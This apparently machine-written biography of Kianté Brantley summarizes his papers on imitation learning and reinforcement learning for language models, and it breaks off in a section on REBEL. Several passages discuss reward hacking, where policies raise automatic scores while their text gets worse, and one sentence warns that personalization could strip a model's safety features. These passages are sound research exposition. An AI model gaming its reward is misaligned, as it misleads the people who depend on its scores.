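# Kianté Brantley: career and research in imitation learning and reinforcement learning for language models

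## Education, appointments and the ideas his research starts from

Kianté Brantley is a computer scientist at Harvard University. He works on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward, and on imitation learning, which trains it from an expert's example. Much of his work applies these methods to language. In August 2026, his page at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, listed him as an investigator there and as an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). He has written nearly all his papers with other people, and many of those who taught or hosted him later became co-authors.

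### From Baltimore County to Harvard

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Brantley earned associate degrees in computer science and mathematics at the Community College of Baltimore County between 2011 and 2013. He then went to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), where he finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2015 and a master's in 2016, with Tim Oates as his adviser. His master's thesis was about pruning a neural network, or removing parts of it, to keep it from fitting its training examples too closely and doing badly on new ones. He later did his doctorate at the University of Maryland, College Park, which is a separate university from UMBC.

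Brantley also worked for the US Department of Defense while he studied. According to an older CV, he worked there from July 2010 to August 2017, starting before community college and continuing into his doctorate. He began with a high-school work-study position and a summer internship. He later worked in software testing, Hadoop engineering (Hadoop is a system for processing large amounts of data across many machines) and cyber data analysis, and his last title was data scientist.

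In 2016 he began a PhD at the University of Maryland, College Park, under Hal Daumé III, who works on machine learning and natural language processing. From 2018, while still a Maryland student, he was a visiting researcher at New York University, hosted by Kyunghyun Cho. His thesis is on using experts to reduce the amount of data that sequential learning needs. He dates it 2021 but gives 2022 as the end of his degree.

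Brantley probably finished his PhD in December 2021 and received the degree in 2022. He defended on 9 December 2021, according to the notice for his *PhD Defense* (2021). Daumé gives the degree year as 2022 in his list of former students, UMIACS's *advisees* (UMIACS is the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies), as does the computer science department in its June 2022 newsletter, the University of Maryland's *The Monthly Build* (2022). Brantley's older CV lists the PhD as ending in December 2022, which looks like a mistake because the same CV lists his next job as starting in February 2022.

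That job was as a postdoctoral associate with Thorsten Joachims at Cornell University. The plan was to study ranking and recommendation, but much of what he published at Cornell was about language models.

Brantley started at Harvard on 1 July 2024 as both assistant professor and Kempner investigator, according to Harvard SEAS's *SEAS welcomes new faculty in Computer Science, Applied Math* (2024). The Kempner Institute's *Timeline* also lists his arrival among the events of 2024. The older CV gives August 2024 as the end of his Cornell post, but he wrote it with a Cornell e-mail address at the top, so August was probably the planned end. Harvard SEAS wrote that he had come from the University of Maryland, which leaves out his two years at Cornell.

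### Internships and fellowships

Brantley spent four summers of his doctorate at Microsoft Research. Miro Dudík and Daumé, his adviser, hosted him in New York in 2018 and 2019. He was at the Montréal laboratory with Geoffrey J. Gordon and Soroush Mehri in 2020, and at Redmond with Yizhe Zhang, Michel Galley and Bill Dolan in 2021. The summers led to four papers, two on learning under constraints with Dudík and others, one on planning with Mehri and Gordon, and one on interactive text generation with a group that included all three Redmond hosts. Gordon and Cho also sat on his examining committee.

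These are his main research awards, with the amounts he gives in the 2024 CV:

| Years | Award | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Department of Defense Graduate Fellowship | $40,000 |
| 2016–2018 | Louis Stokes Alliance for Minority Participation, Bridge to the Doctorate (National Science Foundation) | $80,000 |
| 2018–2020 | ACM SIGHPC/Intel Computational and Data Science Fellowship | $30,000 |
| 2020 | Microsoft Research Dissertation Grant | $25,000 |
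| 2021 | Ann G. Wylie Dissertation Fellowship (University of Maryland) | $15,000 |
| 2022–2024 | Computing Innovation Fellowship | $255,000 |

The Computing Innovation Fellowship paid for his years at Cornell. The Computing Research Association ran the programme with National Science Foundation money, for new PhDs whose job searches the pandemic had disrupted. Each fellow got a two-year position at another institution and a stipend of $75,000 a year, according to the University of Maryland's *Two Ph.D. Students Named 2021 Computing Innovation Fellows*. Two years of stipend come to $150,000, so the figure in his CV presumably includes other costs. In the CIFellows list, his mentor is Joachims and his project title is "Ranking Decisions Aren't Independent".

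The Microsoft grant was the most selective of his awards with known selection figures. Microsoft chose 10 students in North America from about 230 applicants, according to UMIACS's *CLIP Graduate Student Kianté Brantley Receives Microsoft Research Dissertation Grant* (2020).

Brantley co-chaired workshops on interactive learning for natural language processing in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 he gave a talk called "Learning from Interaction" at twelve institutions, including Harvard. "Interaction" is a fair one-word label for his whole career, though the word needs some explaining.

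### A sentence as a series of decisions

Suppose a library posts a long notice that it will close at two o'clock on Friday so that electricians can rewire the reading room. A language model has to summarize the notice in one sentence.

The model produces the sentence one word at a time. (It actually produces tokens, which are often pieces of words, but this example uses whole words for simplicity.) At each step, it takes the notice and the words produced so far and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The library closes", the word "early" might get 60%, "at" 30%, and "penguin" almost 0%. The software draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the sentence, and runs the model again.

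A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. In this example, the situation is the notice and the half-written sentence, the action is the next word, and the policy is the language model. The same terms apply to a robot arm or a video game player, which is why Brantley could move between those fields and language without changing his basic tools.

In the biography that accompanied his defence, Brantley wrote that he was most excited by settings with "a feedback loop between a machine learning agent and the input" it sees. Text generation has such a loop because each word a model writes changes the input for the words that follow, whereas a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If the model writes "closed" where it should have written "closes", it has to continue the sentence from a past-tense verb.

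### Learning from an expert

One way to train the policy is to ask a librarian to write the summary. She writes, "The library closes early on Friday for repairs."

That is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations or answers, with no reward given in advance. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, turns her eight words into eight training examples. The first pairs the notice and an empty page with the answer "The", the second pairs the notice and "The" with "library", and so on to "repairs". Training then raises the probability of the librarian's word at each point. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a photograph labeller, as Brantley remarked in the abstract of his *PhD Proposal*.

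This uses her time efficiently, since one sentence gives a correct answer for every step. But all eight examples start from a sentence that the librarian herself had begun. Once the trained model writes "The library closed", nothing in the training data covers what should come next. A second odd word then becomes more likely, and after that a third. This gap between the situations in training and those the policy's own actions lead to is called covariate shift. More demonstrations make it smaller. Asking the librarian how she would continue from "The library closed" also works, but it requires an expert to be available throughout training.

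A second drawback of copying, which is worse for language than for many other tasks, is that it doesn't reward good answers worded differently from the example. "The library shuts at two on Friday" is a good summary, arguably better than the librarian's because it gives the time. Behaviour cloning gives the model no credit for it because the librarian wrote "closes" after "The library".

### Learning from a reward

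*Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses a judge instead of a demonstration. The model, called the *policy*, writes many complete sentences, and the judge gives each one a number, called the *reward*. It might give 0.9 to "The library shuts at two on Friday" and 0.1 to "The library closed on Friday in 1990". RL then makes the word choices in high-scoring sentences more probable and those in low-scoring sentences less probable, and repeats the process with the changed policy.

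Two of the earlier difficulties go away. The policy trains on its own sentences, so training covers the situations it will meet in use. It can also write better summaries than the librarian, because the judge rewards any good summary, even one unlike hers.

RL loses information because the judge's 0.1 covers a whole sentence and doesn't show whether "closed", "1990" or another word was at fault. The algorithm has to work that out from many other sentences and their scores. It also has to produce a good sentence before it can reinforce one. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10^32 possible strings of eight words, and almost all of them are gibberish that would score zero. A policy that started from random words would in practice never score above zero, so RL on language models begins with a model that already writes fluently.

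Brantley's 2020 grant proposal centred on the amount of trial and error that RL requires. According to UMIACS, he argued that RL needs so many interactions that it is feasible only where a full simulator exists, and that many real systems lack one. He proposed to reduce the number of interactions by drawing on expert knowledge, which he called "annotations".

Text is an unusual case for reinforcement learning (RL). Simulating the effect of an action takes almost no work, because the next state is just the current text with a word added. Scoring the results is much harder, since a person might read and score a few hundred summaries in a day, while RL can easily use hundreds of thousands.

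### How human judgments become a reward

A program can judge the output of some tasks, for instance by checking whether the answer to a sum is correct, but no such program exists for judging whether a summary is good. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead trains a second model to predict how people would judge the output.

In the usual version, the language model writes two summaries of the same notice, and a person picks the better one. People find this easier than giving marks out of ten, and they do it more consistently. Developers use many such choices, over many different texts, to train a *reward model*, which takes a text and a candidate summary and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred summary above the number for the other one. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the comparisons don't show how good either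 summary was in absolute terms. The reward model then replaces the person as judge, and RL proceeds as before, with a score for every sentence that takes little computation to produce.

Flaws in the human comparisons carry over into the reward model's scores. If the people choosing tended to favour longer summaries, the reward model will score length highly and the policy will become long-winded. The reward model was also trained on the kind of sentences the language model wrote at the start, and RL steadily moves the policy away from those. The policy may end up writing sentences that score very well but that any reader would think absurd. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. How best to set up that penalty, and how to run the RL step with it, became a main subject of Brantley's later work.

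### Two answers to one problem

Nobody can write down a rule for good summaries that covers every notice and every half-finished sentence, but people can recognize a good summary, and some can write one. Imitation learning and RL are two ways to train a policy using that knowledge. In imitation learning, the librarian's demonstration shows what should come next at each step, but only along the path she took, and a policy that copies her can't find out that something else would have been better. In RL, a reward can score any path, but the policy has to find out for itself how to improve.

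Imitation learning and reinforcement learning have roughly complementary strengths, so it makes sense to combine them, as developers of language models routinely do. They first train a model on answers that people have written, which is behaviour cloning, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without the first stage, RLHF would be a hopeless search through gibberish.

One algorithm can also combine the two. In his thesis, *Expert-in-the-Loop for Sequential Decisions and Predictions* (2021), Brantley groups together methods that learn a reward from demonstrations and then use RL to optimize it. For the library notice, such a method would find a scoring rule that rates the librarian's summaries above the model's, then train the model to score well under that rule. RLHF works in much the same way, but it learns the reward from people's comparisons instead of demonstrations.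 In the last part of the thesis, the expert supplies only a constraint, and the algorithm has to find a policy that satisfies it. For the summary, the constraint might be that it must never give a wrong closing time.

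## Doctoral research on learning from experts, 2016–2022

In his thesis, *Expert-in-the-Loop for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*, Brantley sorts methods by what they require of the expert. In the first part, the expert answers questions throughout training, and the aim is to ask fewer. The second part covers methods that learn a reward from demonstrations, and the third covers experts who supply only constraints or features of good behaviour. The first two parts address covariate shift.

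### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

In the slides for *Expert-In-The-Loop For Sequential Decision-Making And Predictions*, a talk from his Cornell years, Brantley explains covariate shift with a toy problem that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. The problem has three states, and each run lasts T steps. The right action in the starting state leads to a good state, where the expert spends the rest of the run. The wrong action leads to a bad state that the expert never visits, so the demonstrations don't show how to act there.

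Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and a cloned policy has a 10% chance of making an error at the first step. The starting state makes up 1% of the expert's states, so the policy's error rate on the expert's data is 10% of 1%, or 0.001. But when the policy runs on its own, one run in ten goes wrong at the first step. If the policy also acts wrongly in the bad state that follows, each of those runs has about 100 errors, and the average across all runs is about 10. If the 0.001 error rate had applied independently at every step, the average would have been 0.1.

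*Regret* is how much worse a learned policy performs than the expert. If a behaviour-cloning policy has an error rate of ε on the expert's states, its regret over a task of T steps can reach about εT², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the regret. The toy problem shows that this worst case can occur. Regret is lower in many real tasks because the policy can recover from small errors, as a car that drifts slightly can usually steer back.

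Language researchers call the same problem exposure bias. The summary that went astray after "The library closed" was an example.

### DAgger

The standard remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), was already several years old when Brantley began his doctorate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger starts with ordinary cloning. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert gives the action he or she would have taken in every state the policy visited. DAgger adds those answers to the data, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. A policy that reaches the bad state is therefore trained on examples of how to act there.

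If the policy reaches an error rate ε on the states it visits itself, its regret is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. In the toy problem u is 1, which reduces the 10 errors to 0.1. But when a single mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. More laps of expert driving didn't help the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger fixed much of this too, but it used 100,000 labelled states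 over 20 rounds. A planning program supplied those labels, and few people would have the patience to provide so many.

### LEAQI: asking about fewer words

Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, kept DAgger's loop but tried to ask the expert fewer questions. They chose text labelling, where a human expert could plausibly be available to answer. The program reads a sentence from left to right and tags each word, for example as part of a person's or organization's name. It can also consult an unreliable *heuristic*, such as a list of known names, without using the expert's time. In their example, "After completing his Ph.D., Ellis worked at Bell Labs", the list wrongly tags "Ph.D." as a person and misses "Ellis", but tags "Labs" correctly.

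Their algorithm, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), makes up to three decisions about each word:

1. It measures the gap between the policy's scores for its best and second-best tags. The wider the gap, the more likely LEAQI is to move on without collecting a label. The chance of collecting one is b/(b + gap), with b set to 0.5 in the experiments, so a gap of 0.5 gives a 50% chance and a gap of 4.5 gives 10%.
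2. If it does want a label, a second model, the *difference classifier*, predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic. If it predicts agreement, LEAQI normally trains on the heuristic's tag as though the expert had given it.
3. If it predicts disagreement, LEAQI asks the expert. The answer becomes training data for both the policy and the difference classifier.

The second step has a serious weakness. If the difference classifier wrongly predicts agreement, the algorithm doesn't ask the expert, so the error goes undetected and a wrong tag enters the training data. Computer scientists call this kind of problem *apple tasting*, after a sorter who can tell whether an apple is good only by biting it, and so never finds out that some of the discarded apples were good.

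To catch the classifier's mistakes, LEAQI sometimes asks the expert even when the classifier predicts agreement. It makes these checks with a basic probability of √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of past checks and m is the number of mistakes they revealed. After 100 checks, 3 mistakes give a 20% chance of asking and 15 mistakes give 40%. LEAQI keeps separate counts for each tag the heuristic proposes. It asks more often about common tags because a tag like "not a name" is right for most words, and a classifier could easily learn to accept it every time.

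The team tested LEAQI on three tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Heuristic | Quality of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in English | 14,987 | List of names from Wikipedia | 88% of its finds are right, but it finds only 27% of names |
| Finding key phrases in scientific English | 2,809 | Extraction program that needs no labelled data | 20% of its finds are right, and it finds 44% of phrases |
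| Tagging parts of speech in modern Greek | 1,662 | Dictionary from Wiktionary | Covers 10% of words, with 67% accuracy on those |

Brantley and colleagues compared LEAQI with DAgger, which requests an expert label for every word, and with a version of DAgger that has no heuristic and requests labels only when the policy is uncertain. Both selective methods learned more than DAgger from the same number of expert labels, with the largest advantage for key phrases and a small one for names. LEAQI used the fewest expert labels on all three tasks, although the researchers show the savings as curves and give no overall percentage. On names, it never quite matched the selective DAgger, probably because the difference classifier became overconfident too early.

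Without apple tasting, LEAQI learned to find names and key phrases faster at first but levelled off at a much lower score. Apple tasting made little difference on the Greek task. When the team replaced the heuristic with random tags, LEAQI still did no worse than the selective DAgger, because the classifier soon learned to ignore the tags. This is useful because someone starting on a new language may not know how good a dictionary is.

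The saving in human effort is harder to judge. The "expert" was a simulation that read answers from datasets people had already labelled, and the team measured effort by the number of words labelled. A person has to read a sentence before tagging any word in it, so labelling roughly a tenth of the words would take much more than a tenth of the work. The team also tuned the algorithm's settings on fully labelled data, which a real user wouldn't have, and acknowledged that this was optimistic.

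### DRIL: using disagreement as a warning

For a video game or a robot, there may be only a recording of the expert and nobody to question. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, proposed a method for that case, known as DRIL. It never consults the expert again, but it does need an environment in which the policy can practise. The work also came out of Brantley's time at Microsoft Research, where Wen Sun and Mikael Henaff then worked. (They presented it at a 2020 conference, though Brantley's CV lists it under 2019.)

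DRIL works as follows:

1. It draws five random samples from the demonstrations and clones a separate policy from each. Where the expert left plenty of data, the five policies tend to agree. Elsewhere the data don't settle the matter, and they tend to differ.
2. It uses the variance of their predictions as a cost. In the experiments, the team reduced this to two values, −1 for normal disagreement and +1 for high disagreement. They set the cut-off so that about 98% of the expert's own steps counted as normal.
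3. It trains a further policy by alternating two kinds of update. One is ordinary cloning on the demonstrations. The other is an RL update that lowers the disagreement cost in the states the policy reaches by itself.

The method needs both the RL updates, which push the policy back towards familiar states, and the cloning updates, which train it to copy the expert there. In the paper's example, the expert usually moves forward along a chain of states but in one state steps back 10% of the time. A policy that always steps back there would loop forever and never reach the reward. Because it would still visit only familiar states, its disagreement cost would be about as low as a good policy's, so the cloning cost is needed to distinguish the two.

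Brantley and colleagues proved that DRIL's regret is at most 3uκεT. The new quantity, κ, is small when the demonstrations cover the states a policy is likely to reach and the five policies clearly disagree everywhere else. In the toy problem, the policies have no data about the bad state, so their predictions there spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. This makes κ about 12. DRIL's guarantee is then better than cloning's only beyond 36 steps. It is 3.6 errors against 10 in the 100-step example, but would be 0.72 against 0.4 with 20 steps.

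The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that training gets within ε of the lowest possible cost. RL on a neural network does not guarantee this. The bound is also useful only if κ and u are small, and the team left determining the size of κ on a wider range of problems to future work.

In the experiments, the team used six Atari games and gave each method between 1 and 20 demonstrations from pretrained agents. DRIL beat cloning in most games, often by a wide margin, and in many cases matched the expert. These are the scores from three demonstrations:

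| Method | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2,033.4 |
| DRIL with the raw variance as cost | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1,265.5 |
| DRIL without cloning updates | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

On Breakout, DRIL scores about a hundred times higher than cloning, which barely earns any points. The theorem is about the raw variance, but the version that uses it (second row) did clearly worse. The team attributes this to the raw cost never being negative, which lets a policy reduce its total cost by ending the game early.

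DRIL had much less room to improve on cloning in six continuous-control tasks, most of them involving simulated robots, because cloning matched the expert on several with as few as three demonstrations. DRIL did about as well as cloning on most of the tasks and better on Walker2D, a two-legged walker, when demonstrations were scarce. The team also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the policy when that network fails to do so. They couldn't get GAIL to work on Atari. On the control tasks, it did somewhat better than DRIL on two and worse on two others.

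Brantley, Sun and Henaff disclose on the DRIL code page that a normalization bug made the demonstrations weaker than the published scores of the agents that produced them. The comparison between DRIL and behavioral cloning is probably still valid, since both learned from the same demonstrations. But where the bug applied, a policy that performed as well as the expert was matching a weaker expert than intended.

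### How good is plain cloning?

Brantley returned to this question in *An Empirical Study of Imitation Learning*, which his slides list as under review. He tested DRIL, GAIL and two other methods that learn a reward from demonstrations, each with and without interleaved cloning updates. He also tested some very simple methods, including one that finds the most similar recorded states and copies the expert's actions, and another that uses RL with a reward of 1 at every step. The tasks were 25 control problems, 6 problems with only pixels as input, and 5 language problems.

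Brantley concluded that behaviour cloning is "a very strong baseline" and that adding cloning updates helped regardless of the algorithm or task. He also criticized the common practice of deleting most of the steps from each demonstration, which makes cloning perform worse and makes it easier for new methods to look good.

An independent test supports the team's own finding that the disagreement reward needs to be combined with cloning. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) compared plain cloning with DRIL's reward, without DRIL's cloning updates, on four simulated robots. Cloning scored higher on three of them, by as much as 509 to −1,416, and DRIL's reward scored higher on Walker2D, by 591 to 220. The cloned policies achieved these scores with only one in twenty of the recorded steps. This wasn't a fair test of DRIL as published, because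 it left out half of the algorithm. For the 2024 version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank rebuilt the comparison with different data and a different RL algorithm, and again found that cloning did well when demonstrations were plentiful.

The claim that a method like DRIL beats cloning needs qualification. The Atari gains are large, but they come from long games where early errors can be ruinous, and the control tasks give little reason to expect similar gains elsewhere. There is also some doubt about where the gains come from. DRIL's two-valued reward is positive on nearly every familiar step, so it partly works as a bonus for staying alive, which is a good way to score in many games. Combining cloning with a constant reward would test this explanation. The 2020 paper doesn't include that test, but Brantley added it in the later study. In his stated conclusions from that study, he credits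 the cloning updates and doesn't single out any of the learned rewards.

Language researchers had already been adding a cloning term to RL. Brantley's slides cite two examples, Google's translation system and a summarization model by Romain Paulus and colleagues. Paulus and colleagues had warned that a summary's automatic score could rise without the summary becoming more readable.

### Limits instead of actions

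In some of Brantley's other doctoral papers, the expert leaves more of the decision to the policy. *Non-monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019), with Sean Welleck, Daumé and Kyunghyun Cho, is about models that choose the order in which they write the words of a sentence. For "The library closes early on Friday for repairs", a model might write "Friday" first, then fill in the words to its left and right, splitting each side in the same way. Training starts by imitating an expert that accepts any word from the example sentence that still belongs in the gap, and gradually favours the orders the model itself finds easiest. The results were competitive with ordinary left-to-right writing, without anyone specifying an order.

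*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), with Sobhan Miryoosefi, Daumé, Miro Dudík and Robert Schapire, addresses tasks where a designer can state limits more easily than a reward. The designer picks quantities to measure, such as how often a robot takes an unsafe action, and specifies which average values are acceptable. These values must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. The algorithm turns the limits into a temporary reward, trains a policy on it with ordinary RL, checks which limits the policy breaks, and changes the reward to penalize those violations more. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the trained policies. The mixture meets the limits only on average, so a single run can still break them, which would be a serious problem if the limit concerned safety.

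A 2020 paper with Dudík, Sun and four others extended this work to learning in repeated episodes, including cases with a fixed limit on the resources the policy can use. The last paper in the group, *Successor Feature Sets* (2021), with Soroush Mehri and Geoffrey Gordon, is about planning. It describes all the combinations of future features that different policies could achieve, so that a planner can look up a policy for a new reward or one that matches the features of a new demonstration. Because the method computes these combinations exactly, the experiments were limited to small environments with rules known in advance.

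## Postdoctoral research at Cornell on language models and user feedback, 2022–2024

In most of Brantley's doctoral papers, the policy could copy or consult an expert. At Cornell he worked mainly on language models, and the training signal came increasingly from rewards and user feedback.

### Testing RL on text

In 2022, language researchers disagreed about whether RL was worth the trouble. It was often unstable, unlike supervised training, and few open tools existed for comparing the two. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) set out to supply some in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. Brantley, the third of eight authors, lists the paper as a spotlight at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations.

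The team released a software library, RL4LMs, for training language models with any reward function. They also released GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks (six according to the abstract). The tasks include summarizing news, translating English into German and continuing a film review in a positive tone. Each task comes with automatic scores that serve as rewards.

Their main point of comparison was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm from 2017. In PPO, the policy generates texts, which are then scored. A second network, the *value network*, estimates the score to expect at each point in a text. The difference between the actual and expected score is the *advantage*, and PPO makes words with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also clips each update to limit how much one batch of texts changes the policy. With a typical limit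 of 20%, PPO stops raising the probability of a word that started at 10% once it passes 12%.

The team suspected that RL was unstable on text because a model chooses among so many tokens, about 50,000 for GPT-2. Their algorithm, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO. NLPO keeps a slightly older copy of the policy and, at each step, finds the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 90% of that copy's probability. The policy may choose only from that set. After "The library closes", it could write "early" or "at", but not "penguin". NLPO updates the copy to match the policy at regular intervals, so the mask reflects what the policy has learned about the task.

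All the RL methods also reduced the reward when the model moved away from its starting version, as measured by KL divergence. The film review results show the effect of removing this penalty. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under GPT-2, so lower perplexity suggests more natural writing.

| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
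| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

Without the penalty, the sentiment score rose sharply but the writing got worse. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better.

The results of Ramamurthy and colleagues support a narrower claim than their abstract, which concludes that RL is generally better than supervised training at matching human preferences. On automatic scores, RL alone beat supervised training on only two of the seven tasks, film reviews and casual dialogue, while supervised training followed by RL beat supervised training alone on six. Human raters judged five tasks and preferred the combination on three. On the task of writing a sensible sentence containing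 certain words, the combination had better automatic scores but the raters didn't prefer it, which may be reward hacking that the scores didn't detect.

RL alone did worst on tasks the starting model could barely do. On those tasks, the KL penalty kept the policy close to that model, and the policy learned to repeat pieces of its input. Using a supervised model as the reference policy reduced the problem.

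NLPO beat PPO on the automatic scores for all seven tasks, though the margin on film reviews was tiny, and PPO had a slightly higher sentiment score there after supervised training. Brantley and his Cornell colleagues did not include NLPO among the baselines in the RL paper they published two years later.

The team also compared spending a fixed budget on demonstrations with spending it on labels for a reward. On film reviews, RL with a learned reward did better than supervised training on five times as much data. The test somewhat favours RL, because the reward and the final score came from two sentiment classifiers of the same kind. In a separate trial, the team trained a reward model on people's choices between the two sentences in each of 417 pairs. Raters preferred the resulting policy's sentences 682 times and those of a policy trained on an automatic score 587 times, a modest but statistically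 significant difference.

The policies in these tests had 117 million or 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Developers have since settled the general question in practice by making RL a routine part of post-training.

### Simulated users

A reward arrives when the text is finished, but someone using a writing program can help while it is still being written. In *Interactive Text Generation*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) trained models to use that help, with a program standing in for the user. The paper grew out of Brantley's internship at Microsoft.

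The program has a goal sentence that the model isn't given. It inserts, deletes or replaces a few individual words in the draft, usually the most informative ones, and the model then revises the whole draft. In one example, the goal was "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) begins again after a two-year shutdown." Given only "(LHC)", the model generated a sentence about a Mars Space Telescope. After a few rounds of edits, it generated one saying that the Large Hadron Collider "will end a two-year shutdown".

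The team trained the model with DAgger. The expert's answers took no extra work to get, because the right answer is always the goal sentence. The best version of the model edits the draft word by word instead of writing it out again.

The researchers tested whether interaction itself helps by giving the model six word edits, either all at once or two at a time over three rounds. Spreading them out raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the goal text, by about 7 percentage points, probably because the model can predict some words between rounds, leaving the user's edits for those it can't. Human judges found the interactive version closer to the goal's meaning in about 54% of comparisons and the other version closer in 37%, with the rest ties. The interactive version was slightly less fluent.

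The model worked on single news sentences of at most 64 tokens, and no real users took part. The simulated user also starts with an exact goal, whereas people often decide what they want while looking at a draft. Later researchers have tried to make the simulation more realistic. In *MIMESIS* (2026), for instance, the user simulator learns from human conversations before it helps train an agent.

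### Learning from edits

Suppose a model drafts "The library closed on Friday", and the librarian changes "closed" to "closes" and sends it. Her version is better than the draft, but it leaves out the time, so it isn't the best possible summary. Behaviour cloning would still treat it as the correct answer.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that a user's edited text is better than the model's draft in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had applied the same idea to search engines in *Coactive Learning*, using clicks to infer how a ranking could be improved. Ordinary RLHF requires someone to compare two texts, whereas users make edits as part of their normal work.

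The team measures the quality of an edit by α, the share of the gap between the draft and the best answer that the edit closes. If the draft is worth 0.4 to the user, the edit 0.5 and the best answer 0.9, then α is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. They proved that the average regret, measured here against the best answer, is at most

(average error of the preference learner + average shortfall from bad edits) / α

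An α of 0.2 therefore multiplies both kinds of error by five. The algorithm can run without α as an input. Some edits may make the text worse, which adds to the second term. But the bound is useful only if the learner learns to predict accurately which text the user prefers, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

Their training method, CoRLL, repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes one or more drafts, and CoRLL shows the user the one that the policy itself rates highest.
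2. The user edits it.
3. CoRLL stores the pair, with the edited text marked as the better one.
4. After collecting a batch, typically 64 pairs, it makes one update with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, compared with what a fixed reference policy would give, and needs no separate reward model.

The experiments tested models with 124 million, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions helpfully. A stronger language model simulated the user. In one version it rewrote only the last few tokens of a draft, and in another it supplied a whole new text chosen to be only slightly better. CoRLL learned from both, and it kept improving even when many of the revisions made the text worse. On the question-answering task, the share of such revisions passed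 45% late in training.

With GPT-4 as judge, the trained summarizer beat its starting model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. On question answering, the rates were 59% and 54%. Part of this lead probably comes from the fact that CoRLL's pairs contain text by the stronger model, while the ordinary comparisons were between two of the learner's own texts. The team argues that this is a real advantage of edits, since they lead the learner to answers it might never produce on its own, but that advantage depends on the user writing better than the learner.

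The simulated user was also convenient because the reward used to generate its feedback was the main measure of success. A real person might edit a draft to add a fact the model couldn't have known, or to suit a passing mood. Tucker and colleagues also warn that collecting edits raises privacy problems, and that personalization could be used to remove a model's safety features.

Other researchers soon tried different ways of learning from ordinary use. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Ge Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) used edits to infer a description of each user's preferences. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model uses users' replies in past conversations to assess whether its answers were good. Results with real users have been mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers increased "Love"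 reactions by 28% in live tests. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that feedback taken from real conversations helped on short questions and not on longer, more complex ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used mouse movements and gaze to raise a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

### REBEL and the cost of PPO

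DPO uses only which of two texts is better, so it ignores how much better, even when a reward model has scored both. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed an RL algorithm that trains on the size of the difference. Zhaolin Gao was the lead author, and the nine co-authors included Brantley, Joachims, Wen Sun (who had worked on DRIL) and Drew Bagnell (one of the inventors of DAgger). Brantley had moved to Harvard by the time of the final version.

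The team wanted something simpler than PPO, which by then was the usual RL algorithm for language models. PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the value network and the reward model. If each model has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the four take up 56 gigabytes, plus the extra memory that training needs.

PPO's developers had also designed it for small networks learning control tasks from scratch, and Gao and colleagues argue that some parts of it are poorly suited to language models. Clipping stops PPO from pushing a probability further once it has moved too far, but doesn't pull it back, so it can't guarantee that the new policy stays near the old one. PPO also makes no use of the samples it clips, and its results can vary widely with small details of the code.

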